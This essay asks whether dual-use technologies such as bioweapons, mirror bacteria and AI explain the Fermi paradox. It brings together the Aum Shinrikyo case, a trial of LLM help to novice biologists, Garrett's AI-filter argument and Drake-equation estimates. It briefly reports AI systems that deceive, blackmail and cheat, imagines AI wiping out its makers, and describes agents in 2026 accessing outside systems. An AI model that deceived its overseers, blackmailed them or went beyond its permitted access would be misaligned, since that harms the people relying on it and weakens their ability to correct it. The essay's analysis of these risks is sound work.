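So far the main protection against biological attacks by small groups may have been that they are hard to carry out. Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of followers, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars and several trained scientists, one of whom had studied virology as a graduate student. In the early 1990s it tried repeatedly to produce and spread botulinum toxin and anthrax. In the summer of 1993 members sprayed what they thought was anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, and scientists later found that the bacteria were harmless. The cult's chemical weapons were much more effective, and its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

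Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and several colleagues interviewed former members for a 2011 report. They attributed the failure partly to a lack of tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain through practice and by working beside someone who already has it. A secretive group struggles to acquire such skill because it can't hire freely or ask outsiders what it is doing wrong.

One cult's failure thirty years ago is weak evidence, and the barrier doesn't stop everyone. The Soviet programme overcame it with a large staff and plenty of time. Some people already have the skill. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on defences against anthrax for the US Army. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove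 where the anthrax came from.

The risk may depend heavily on how many people have the necessary skill, as a rough calculation shows. If Bostrom's apocalyptic residual is one person in a million, and is no more common among the nearly 180,000 genetics authors Sotos counted than elsewhere, the expected number among them is about 0.18. Spreading the experts' skill to everyone else would therefore matter far more than a modest change in people's motives.

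### A trial with 153 novices

Language models are the obvious candidate for passing on such skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomised trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no experience of such work, most of them undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

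The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus, and the main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The models may have helped somewhat with the easier steps. Of the people with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that assistance makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62,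 so assistance could modestly reduce the chance of success or more than double it.

The trial was too small to show much more. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent in the two groups, but there were so few successes that they calculate they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, as one would expect if much of the skill is easier to show than to describe. But more than half of the people without language models grew cells with no teacher, though specialists had expected this to depend on mentoring. Tacit skill may be a real barrier, but a higher one at some steps than at others.

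The trial can't show what newer models do, because every model in it dates from August 2025 or earlier. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. People may also have become better at using such systems. AI companies that set thresholds for biological risk need evidence about the model they are about to release, and a trial of earlier models provides only limited evidence about it. The participants' task was also easier than it would be in reality in one respect, because they worked in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials already there.

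### Which biological dangers are general?

Any evolved organism probably has parasites. Wherever some creatures gather energy and build complicated bodies, others can do well by stealing from them. This doesn't seem to depend on Earth's chemistry. Around 1990 the biologist Tom Ray filled a computer with small programs that copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for space in its memory. He hadn't written any parasites into the system, but shorter programs soon appeared that could reproduce only by using their neighbours' copying instructions.

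Whether parasites can ruin a civilisation is another matter, and it depends on how its members live. Let R be the average number of others whom one infected individual infects at the start of an outbreak. Then

R = contacts per day × chance of infection per contact × days infectious.

If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out. A disease that spreads widely in one species, with an R of 1.8, would have an R of 0.9 in another species whose members met half as often. A solitary species might therefore never have a large epidemic, although its members would still need enough contact to teach each other and trade.

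Even a disease that spreads well usually misses somebody. In the simplest model, where everyone mixes evenly and nobody changes their behaviour, the share s who are never infected satisfies

s = e^(−R(1 − s)).

| R | Share never infected |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 42% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.7% |

With an R of 3, about 480 million of today's eight billion people would escape infection. Real populations don't mix evenly, so more would probably escape in remote places. A species living in one enormous colony might have no remote places.

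Genetic variety protects a species too. In 1950 the Australian government released the myxoma virus to get rid of the country's rabbits. At first it killed more than 99 per cent of those it infected, and the population fell from perhaps 600 million to 100 million within a few years. But some rabbits were harder to kill, and their descendants inherited the resistance. Milder strains of the virus also spread better, because their hosts lived longer. The population regained much of its former size. If the rabbits had been nearly identical genetically, natural selection would have had less resistance to act on.

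Prior exposure also matters. Smallpox and other Old World diseases reached the Americas after 1492, where nobody had been exposed to them. Together with war and enslavement, they may have killed as much as 90 per cent of the population in some regions. A species that had always travelled widely would have shared its diseases early and might have fewer such epidemics, though a new germ would also spread through its whole population faster.

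So infectious disease is probably universal, but its power to destroy a society depends on local conditions. Disease has occasionally wiped out whole species, however. A 2019 study led by Ben Scheele linked a fungus to declines in at least 501 amphibian species, including 90 presumed extinct, although other researchers have questioned the count. The fungus can persist in tougher species that share the same ponds, so it doesn't die out when a vulnerable species becomes rare. The equations above omit this possibility because they describe a disease with only one host.

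### Mirror life

Scientists have identified mirror bacteria as one danger that might threaten a whole biosphere in this way. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms.

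In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues (2024) warned that nobody should build a mirror bacterium. The group had 38 members, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, and published a 299-page technical report alongside the article. They worry that immune systems, which recognise much of what they attack by its shape, might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. If it escaped from a laboratory, it could then infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

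The danger from mirror bacteria is uncertain. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* acknowledges that a mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, says British scientific advisers have noted that reversed molecules might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. No such organism exists, so the case for the danger rests on general biology and on experiments with individual mirror molecules.

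If the danger is real, it could be very general. A protein works because its chain folds into a particular shape, and a chain with a random mixture of left-handed and right-handed parts wouldn't fold reliably. Complex life elsewhere would therefore probably use only one hand, left or right, for each kind of molecule, and its defences would have evolved against organisms of the same hand. The exceptions would be a planet where both kinds of life had arisen and survived, or one whose organisms protected themselves in ways that didn't depend on molecular shape.

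Mirror life also resembles Bostrom's Type-0 vulnerability, a hidden risk that careful people take by mistake. Several scientists who signed the warning had previously considered mirror organisms a worthwhile long-term goal. Researchers also have a medical reason to study mirror molecules, which might make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Without the 2024 analysis, a well-meaning laboratory might have kept working towards mirror organisms.

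The response has been quick by the usual standards. Researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. A one-line footnote in the American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. KZ24 also reports a warning from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers and a conference in Singapore that September. The signers of the original warning thought the ability to create mirror organisms was at least a decade away, so all this has happened well before anyone could build one.

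That is evidence against a universal lag. Szilard had a similar amount of warning about the atomic bomb, and governments used that time to start building one. The difference seems to be mostly in what people stood to gain. A state can threaten an enemy with a bomb, but it has little military use for a bacterium that might kill its own citizens and crops. Drug companies can make mirror molecules without making mirror organisms. Few people seem to fear losing a race to build mirror life. Restraint can evidently come before the capability when people have to give up very little, which should hold for other species as well.

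The restraint on mirror life still has to last. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might think, even though nearly everyone in the field agrees that it should not be created. An article in Think Global Health, by some of the people behind the statement, says that scientists' self-restraint is not enough and that governments need lasting policies. If a hundred laboratories eventually became able to create a mirror bacterium, and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in any year, the chance that at least one had done it within seven years would be about a half (1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50).

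A success like this one also doesn't necessarily refute the convergence argument. A species meets the threshold if it is too late in governing even one technology that could destroy it, however early it governs the others. Humans began restricting mirror life about ten years ahead of time, but they are taking 25 years to put binding checks on even part of the market for synthetic DNA.

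## What does artificial intelligence add?

Bombs and germs can't make plans, so governments can control them by restraining only the people who might use or mishandle them. Artificial intelligence (AI) may itself need restraining, because a system that can pursue a goal for days without supervision could do damage that nobody ordered. AI would then increase D, the damage a society could do to itself, and make that damage harder to prevent.

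In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It has 50 million members, each far more capable than any Nobel prizewinner, and it takes ten mental steps for every one that humans take. Whether such a country would attack anyone depends on its members' goals. Amodei rejects the view that AI will simply do as it is told, because developers have already seen their systems deceive, blackmail and cheat. He also rejects the theory that training will inevitably make AI seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He argues that this theory assumes a single narrow goal, whereas real systems pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. He worries instead that some of the strange behaviour that emerges in training will be both persistent and destructive. That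 is a good reason for concern, but it doesn't show that every species' AI would attack its makers.

AI could also make the other dangers easier to bring about. Amodei thinks the same person seldom has both the skill to make a biological weapon and the desire to kill millions. AI could give the skill to those who have the desire, although the trial with 153 novices found no clear sign that the models of mid-2025 did so. AI that can do research would also speed up invention, which Bostrom compares to drawing balls from an urn. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that such AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, and that the results would probably include new weapons of mass destruction.

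AI might also strengthen governance, since the same report expects it to create opportunities for better collective decisions. AI could check orders for synthetic DNA or search satellite pictures for hidden factories, and Bostrom's surveillance scheme would be impossible without it. Amodei hopes that trustworthy AI would help people anticipate new problems, but he warns that a democracy could turn its defensive tools on its own citizens.

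Governance can fall further behind research even if AI speeds up both. Suppose AI makes research ten times as fast and law-making three times as fast. A law that used to take five years would take 20 months, but in those 20 months researchers would make as much progress as they used to make in nearly 17 years.

### Garrett's argument

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett argues that AI could be the Great Filter. He assumes that other civilisations arise in the Milky Way and develop AI early in their technical history.

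Garrett describes two ways in which AI could destroy a technological civilisation. Rival groups would probably turn AI into a weapon before it became much more intelligent than they were. It might make decisions so fast that a conflict escalated far beyond what anyone intended, perhaps into a nuclear war that destroyed both the AI and its makers. A civilisation that avoided this might build a superintelligence, which would far surpass its makers and improve itself too quickly for them to supervise. It might treat living creatures as a nuisance because they need so much energy and space, and could then kill them with an engineered virus.

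Garrett argues that a species spread over several planets could survive an AI disaster on one of them, and could test dangerous systems on isolated outposts. But he thinks humans may build a superintelligence within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement on another planet could take many decades or even centuries. He expects other species to develop the two technologies in the same order, because progress in AI depends mostly on data and computing, while space travel has to overcome shortages of energy, the limits of materials and a harsh environment. He doubts that regulation will prevent such a disaster, because countries have different interests, some will get around the rules, and AI will probably change faster than the rules do.

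Garrett infers from this that a technical civilisation typically lasts about 100 to 200 years. He doesn't say when that period begins, but L in the Drake equation is the number of years during which others could detect a civilisation's radio signals. Counting from around 1920, when regular radio broadcasting began on Earth, human civilisation would end between 2020 and 2120. Ours is the only civilisation we know, and it has already outlasted the lower figure. The range comes from human history and forecasts about human technology, so it isn't independent evidence about other civilisations.

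Garrett then compares his estimate with the silence of the sky. He puts the astronomical factors in the Drake equation at about 0.1 and, optimistically, gives the factors for life, intelligence and technology a combined value of 0.1 as well. That makes one new civilisation per century, so

N ≈ 0.01 × L,

and a lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives only one or two civilisations in the Galaxy at a time. It would be no surprise that astronomers haven't found them.

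However, much longer lifetimes would also fit the silence. If civilisations lasted 10,000 years, there would be about a hundred of them among more than 100 billion stars, and radio astronomers have searched only a small fraction of those stars closely. Garrett notes that biologists prefer far lower values for the uncertain factors. If the product of those factors were one in a million, even civilisations that lasted a million years would usually be alone in the Galaxy (0.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁶ = 0.1). The silence is therefore very weak evidence about whether AI kills civilisations.

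Settling other planets may also protect a species less well against AI than Garrett suggests. Software can travel by radio, and a message reaches Mars in 3 to 22 minutes. To be safe, an outpost would have to refuse most communication with the home planet.

### What if the machines replace their makers?

The main objection to Garrett's theory is that an AI that killed its makers would itself be a technological civilisation. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, an internet forum post about unfriendly AI (UFAI), develops this objection from a remark by Hanson. Hanson said that the disaster that stops civilisations from spreading can't be an unfriendly superintelligence, because we should be able to see one. It could use the resources of other star systems just as its makers might have done.

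The post also points out that the fear of an expanding AI and the fear that most of the Great Filter lies ahead of us count against each other. If AI is the main danger to civilisations like ours, and AIs that take over go on to spread through space, the lack of any sign of them suggests that few civilisations get as far as we have, which would put most of the filter behind us. If most of it is still ahead, the chief danger is probably something other than an AI that expands.

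Garrett accepts that a civilisation of machines would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration" and takes the absence of galaxy-wide civilisations as further evidence of a filter. That concession counts against his own argument, because only one of his two routes to extinction, an AI-driven war, explains why the machines would die too. The other, an engineered virus, would kill the makers and leave the computers running.

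His optimistic figures make the difficulty worse. One new civilisation per century comes to 50 million over the past five billion years. If one in a million had left behind machines that spread visibly, there would have been 50 such expansions, and most would have had more than a billion years to cross the Galaxy. For the explanation to hold, AI would have to destroy itself along with its makers almost every time.

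This is a strong objection to AI as an explanation for the silent sky, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. A species that dies out has been destroyed whether or not its machines go on to settle the Galaxy. AI could bring every species to the dual-use threshold, and even kill most of them, without being the Great Filter.

### Machines that die or stay at home

One reply is that the machines would usually stop working after their makers died out. This is plausible as long as computers depend on people to run the mines, power stations and chip factories. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, thinks this dependence would never end. He proposes that civilisations disappear because their populations shrink. Machines would take over more and more of the work, but he thinks they will not become conscious, so they would remain tools and stop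 once nobody was left.

Machines probably would not need to be conscious to outlast the civilisation that built them. A factory that could repair itself and find its own raw materials would keep running whether or not it had any experiences. A shrinking population would have a strong reason to build such machines, because its last members would need care. War seems more likely than population decline to destroy both the civilisation and its machines, because it could happen suddenly, before the machines could manage alone.

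Machines might also destroy themselves. The forum post *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that most unfriendly AIs may be unstable. An AI might have goals that contradict each other or that change whenever it examines them. Some AIs probably would fail in this way. But this would explain the silence only if nearly all of them fell within a rather narrow range of stability, where they could wipe out a species but would break down before they could spread.

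Alternatively, the machines may survive but choose not to expand. The astronomer Sergey Popov argued in May 2026 that civilisations will hand their most complicated decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see no point in conquering the Galaxy if the motive was mainly prestige or romance. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) instead predicts that AIs will spread almost everywhere, but so thinly and efficiently that they would leave no trace we could detect.

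Theories like Popov's must assume that all advanced aliens behave alike. Centauri Dreams' *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2022) describes this as their main weakness, since a single expansionist civilisation could spread across the Galaxy. Artificial minds might behave more uniformly than biological ones if good reasoning led them all to the same conclusion. But an agent uses reasoning to work out how to reach its goals, and AIs built by different species would probably start with different goals.

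### Machines we can't see

Garrett has since offered a different explanation for the silence. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, suggests that advanced civilisations may be common and long-lived but stop using any technology that we can detect. In his model, technology grows exponentially at a rate α, and we can detect a civilisation only while its technology is between a lower level K₁ and an upper level K₂. The time it stays visible is

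τ = ln(K₂/K₁) / α.

He assumes that a technology improves about a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete, which makes the logarithm about 14.

| Time for technology to double | Time the civilisation is detectable |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 2,000 years |
| 25 years | 500 years |
| 5 years | 100 years |
| 1 year | 20 years |

With a doubling time of five years, a civilisation is visible for about as long as the civilisations in Garrett's earlier paper survive. He puts each figure into the same equation and gets the same result, one or two detectable civilisations. Astronomers therefore can't tell from radio silence whether AI destroyed other civilisations or gave them something better than radio.

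Astronomers could learn more from large structures. Garrett acknowledges that a swarm of solar collectors around a star might last for millions of years and would give off waste heat however its owners communicated. Searches for such heat have found no galaxy that a civilisation has obviously taken over.

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (June 2026), the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev also tries to explain the lack of structures. He thinks the decisive step comes when a civilisation can use AI to run and extend its industry in space without regular help from its home planet. After that, sending probes to other stars would take few of its resources. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light has about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, roughly the energy of the sunlight that falls on one square kilometre of space near Earth in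 nine hours. By launching one probe a year for 10,000 years, a civilisation could reach every star system within 100 light years.

Ivliev's reason for sending them is insurance. Let p be the chance that some catastrophe destroys everything a civilisation has in one place, V the value it puts on survival and c the cost of the probes. Sending them makes sense when

pV > c.

He argues that because c is tiny, at least some civilisations would expand, even if their AI had no interest in glory. But he expects this "quiet expansion" to consist of small probes, archives and stores of genetic material, rather than the huge engineering projects that astronomers usually look for.

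Ivliev concludes that old, stable civilisations able to spread through quiet machines probably never arose anywhere from which they could have reached us, because some trace of them should be here. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory, because the quieter the expansion, the less we can infer from not having noticed it. He also says that searches for alien objects in the Solar System are underdeveloped, so a small dead probe on an asteroid could easily have escaped notice.

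Ivliev may also underestimate the risk of keeping distant copies of an AI as insurance. A copy could change over thousands of years and come back as a rival. He assumes that the senders could shut down any probe, but an order to a probe 100 light years away would take a century to arrive, and the probe would have to obey it. Still, his argument requires only a few civilisations to accept the risk. The roboticist Alex Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, also thinks that probes that copy themselves are a rational way to explore the Galaxy, whether the motive is curiosity or defence.

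Very fast expansion could hide machines too. If they start d light years away and travel at a fraction v of the speed of light, the light from their departure reaches us before they do by

d × (1/v − 1) years.

Machines travelling from 100,000 light years away at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light would arrive only about a century after the first sign of them. Commenters on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* disagree over how much this helps explain why we see no such machines. The short delay explains why we might not see a wave of them that is on its way, but not why no earlier wave arrived during Earth's 4.5 billion years.

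### Amodei's thousands of worlds

Amodei begins his essay with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask the aliens how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Amodei thinks humans are entering the same passage with AI, and he calls it "both turbulent and inevitable". In his closing pages, he imagines the same story on thousands of worlds, where a species learns to use tools, survives industrialisation and nuclear weapons, and then faces its last and hardest test when it learns to make machines that think.

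He says only that he can imagine this, but he gives reasons why humans, at least, couldn't have avoided the test. He says powerful AI needs little more than the right data and a great deal of computing power, and that its invention was probably inevitable once people had the transistor, or perhaps even fire. If one company refused to build it, he argues, others would do so almost as quickly, and authoritarian states would carry on even if every democracy stopped.

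These reasons don't apply equally to other planets. If the recipe really is simple, it should be simple everywhere. But another species may not have competing companies or political systems to force it onward. Amodei also thinks that democracies could slow their rivals by a few years by refusing to sell them advanced chips and chip-making machines. So even in his account, governments have some influence over how fast AI arrives.

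He thinks humanity has a good chance of getting through the test, and says the outcome will depend on our character and determination as a species. His essay therefore supports the idea that many species reach the threshold, but not the claim that most of them die as a result.

Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He runs a company that sells AI, so this belief is convenient for him, but it could still be true. Some events later in 2026 partly tested it.

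### Rules, pauses and a voluntary accord

AI has improved much faster than governments normally make laws. Amodei cites an assessment by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, which found that Anthropic's best model at the time he wrote could complete about half of the tasks that take a person four hours. METR had earlier found that the length of tasks AI systems could complete about half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster towards the end of that period.

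The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The Act came into force in August 2024, but the Commission couldn't fine the makers of those models until August 2026, 64 months after the proposal. The main rules for high-risk uses apply later still. At METR's slower rate, 64 months is long enough for nine doublings, which would make the tasks that AI can handle about 500 times as long (2⁹ = 512).

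A longer task isn't necessarily more harmful, so this doesn't make AI 500 times as dangerous. But when lawmakers started, nobody had yet seen the systems they were trying to regulate. American states have moved faster with narrower laws. Amodei notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act exempt companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. This is reasonable while the most capable models are very expensive to build, but if the cost falls, smaller companies could build dangerous models that the laws don't cover.

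In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) accessed outside computer systems while being run by their own developers. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work. In September, the White House and leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary safety accord.

The pauses are evidence against the strongest form of lag, because a company can stop its own work in days, while a parliament needs years to pass a law. They also count against a strict reading of Amodei's claim, because competing companies did stop some of their work, even though this put them at a disadvantage.

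They are much weaker evidence that governance is keeping up. The developers learned what their agents could do partly from incidents that had already happened, much as governments learned from the Titanic. A pause also gains little time by itself. If AI capability doubles every four months, a company that stops for a month will resume at about 84 per cent of the capability it would otherwise have reached (2^(−1/4) ≈ 0.84). The pause could still help a great deal if the company uses the month to make its systems safer. If it doesn't, the pause slows D slightly and leaves G unchanged.

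The company also decides whether to restart, and it has investors to satisfy and competitors that may not have stopped. A voluntary accord changes little, because a company can leave when staying becomes expensive. The scientists who agreed not to create mirror bacteria had an easier promise to keep, since they had little to gain from breaking it. Amodei says AI could be worth trillions of dollars a year, and calls this a trap that makes it very hard for civilisation to restrain AI at all.

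### Would every species build it?

The best reason to expect AI in other civilisations is that intelligence is possible. Before 1945 nobody could be sure that a nuclear bomb would work, but any species that wonders whether matter can think already has an example in its own brain. No known law of physics restricts thinking to living cells, so a species that understood how its brain worked could try to reproduce the important parts in another material.

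A species might also need help from artificial intelligence. An article in Scientific American argues that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of organic brains, and that human brains may already be close to the limit. Individuals could partly make up for this by working in groups and writing things down, as humans do, but some problems would probably still be too hard for them or take too long to solve. They might instead try to breed cleverer members of their own species. That would be slower than building AI and would carry some of the same dangers, because the new minds might not share their makers' interests.

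In a comment on *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, James Miller points out that since many humans fear AI, other intelligent species might fear it too and decide not to develop it. He therefore expects the Great Filter to be something that hardly anyone fears. Humans are building AI despite their fear, which counts against his argument, but much of the reason is rivalry, which another species might not have.

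The speed of recent progress is more likely to be specific to humans, and cheap chips are a large part of it. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for half a century. Those 25 doublings multiplied it by more than 30 million. Chipmakers could afford this because people kept buying computers and telephones, and the processors that researchers first used to speed up modern AI had been designed for video games. If each doubling had taken ten years, the same improvement would have taken 250 years. Garrett's argument depends on AI arriving before self-sustaining settlements on other planets, and a delay that long could easily reverse the order.

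Recorded text is another advantage that other species might not have. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words. Someone who spoke 16,000 words a day for 70 years would say about 400 million words, so the models learned from as many words as some 27,000 people would speak in their lives. Humans already had this text because they had been writing for thousands of years and had put much of it on the internet for reasons unrelated to AI. A species that communicated by smell, or never wrote anything down, would have to collect data specifically for training.

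It might begin instead with machines that learn by moving around and handling things. Ellery thinks this would be a better route to superintelligence, because language models suit the human social world and lack direct contact with the physical one. AI of this kind could be dangerous in different ways. Amodei doubts that AI will single-mindedly seek power, partly because it absorbs a variety of humanlike motives from human writing. A machine that had learned only from moving objects around might not absorb such motives.

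Text may also have made AI harder to control. Amodei says that training an AI is more like growing something than building it, and developers have produced very capable systems without understanding in detail how they work. A species without a huge store of text might have had to work out a good theory of minds before it could build AI. Its AI would arrive later, and its engineers would understand it much better.

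## What can one planet and a silent sky tell us?

Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI are all human inventions, so studying them can't show directly what happens to other species. The other evidence is that astronomers have found no sign of another civilisation, and that the only civilisation we know of has survived the 81 years since its first nuclear test.

### How deadly a technology would have to be

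A technology could explain the silent sky by itself only if it met both of Bostrom's conditions: virtually all advanced civilisations discover it, and the discovery almost always ends in existential disaster. Suppose that M civilisations arise, a share q of them discover the technology, and it destroys a share d of those that do. The number left is

M × (1 − qd).

The table shows how many remain out of a million.

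| Share that discover it | Share of discoverers destroyed | Civilisations left |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 500,000 |
| 100% | 99% | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | about 2,000 |
| 100% | 99.99% | 100 |
| 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 2 |

If a million civilisations all discovered a technology that destroyed 99 per cent of them, 10,000 would survive. Bostrom argues that one expansionist civilisation would be enough to fill the Galaxy. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, also say that the self-destruction of 99 per cent of civilisations would do little to explain why we see none. Some survivors might stay at home or be hard to detect, but if even one in a hundred were visible, astronomers would still have 100 to find.

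No known danger looks this reliable. Even a hidden danger in a physics experiment would not destroy a species that had settled other stars before running it. Berezin (2019), in *Solving the Fermi paradox without assumptions*, tries to derive a universal collapse from definitions of life and intelligence, but his proof requires civilisations to gather their wealth in one place until it becomes a black hole.

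### An empty sky without any disaster

A million civilisations may never have arisen. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the Fermi paradox comes largely from a mistake about uncertainty. People usually multiply together one best guess for each factor in the Drake equation, as if they knew every factor exactly.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the chance of a civilisation arising at a star is the product of nine factors, and that each could equally well be anything from 0 to 0.2. If we use the best guess for each factor, 0.1, the product is one in a billion. We would then expect 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty in about 21 per cent of cases, because a few low factors are enough to make the product tiny.

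Sandberg and colleagues first applied this method to the real equation by randomly recombining the estimates that other researchers had published for each factor. They found a 30 per cent chance that the expected number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy is below one, which they treat as the chance that we are alone in it. They then chose their own ranges, including 100 years to 10 billion years for L, the average time a civilisation stays detectable. By far the widest range was for the origin of life, which they think is uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude on present knowledge. Nobody knows how life began, how much of a young planet's surface was suitable for it, or how many unlikely chemical events it required.

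With these ranges, the mean number of civilisations in the Galaxy is 27 million, but the median is only 0.32. A few very optimistic draws account for most of the mean. Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy at 52 per cent, and in the whole observable universe at 38 per cent. These figures don't yet account for the silence. The next table shows how different kinds of negative evidence change them.

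| Evidence | Chance we are alone in the Galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe | Median L (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 1,000,000 |
| No civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% | 860,000 |
| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% | 450,000 |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% | 900,000 |
| Nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 1,000,000 |

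The silence greatly reduces their estimate of how often life begins, but it lowers their median estimate of a civilisation's lifetime, L, by a little over half at most. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence about whether humans will soon go extinct. Their estimate of L spans about eight orders of magnitude, while their estimate of how often life begins spans 200, so rare life can explain an empty sky far more easily than short-lived civilisations can.

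The last row is less informative about lifetimes than it looks. Its formula depends on N/L, the rate at which civilisations arise. It assumes they can settle the Galaxy however long they last, so it couldn't have shown that civilisations die before they can spread. The ranges are also judgements. Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion about extinction could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude.

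Even a much simpler calculation suggests that the silence should change our minds only moderately. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that life or intelligence is rare enough to explain the silence, and a separate 5 per cent chance that almost all civilisations destroy themselves. Universal self-destruction would guarantee a silent sky, but without it, the chance of silence would still be 50 per cent. The silence therefore doubles the odds of universal self-destruction, raising its probability from 5 per cent to about 9.5 per cent.

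If most species survive the dual-use threshold, we can infer almost nothing about it from the silence. Suppose every civilisation meets the threshold and half survive. This halves N, the expected number of civilisations we could see. The chance of seeing none is about e^(−N), so if N would otherwise have been 0.01, that chance rises from 99.0 to 99.5 per cent. If N would otherwise have been a million, it is still half a million, and the silence is just as hard to explain. We therefore can't use the silence to distinguish a galaxy where every civilisation meets the threshold and half survive from one where none ever meets it.

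### Were humans improbable?

Rare life is a good explanation for the silent sky only if some step on the way to a civilisation is improbable. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that one is. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of roughly ten billion years, and Carter could think of no reason why evolution should take about as long as a star burns. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. It would then never appear on most planets, and on the few where it did, it would usually appear late in the period when the planet could support life.

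Carter attributed the delay to a small number of "hard steps", which his later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), defines as steps that are unlikely to happen in the time available. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing all of them by time t grows roughly as tⁿ. On planets where all n steps happen, the last one therefore comes, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period, or halfway if there is only one step. Newer models suggest that Earth has only about another billion years before it becomes too hot or too short of carbon dioxide for most life. Humans would then have arrived about 80 per cent of the way through, which fits four or five hard steps.

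*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation without any hard steps. It examines five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable.

But a step can look unique because its other examples have died out. Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. The amoeba *Paulinella* did much the same thing independently about 100 million years ago, though biologists long thought it had happened only once. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the step had happened twice.

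Once a step in the history of life has happened, it can also prevent the same step from happening again. Early life eventually filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun. Any new form of life would also have had to compete with organisms that already used the available food and space.

Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of humans to the slow change in Earth's air. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere reliably reached that level only about 400 million years ago, so Earth has been suitable for humans for only about the last 9 per cent of its history. The environment held evolution back for most of Earth's history, whereas Carter had assumed that nothing external did.

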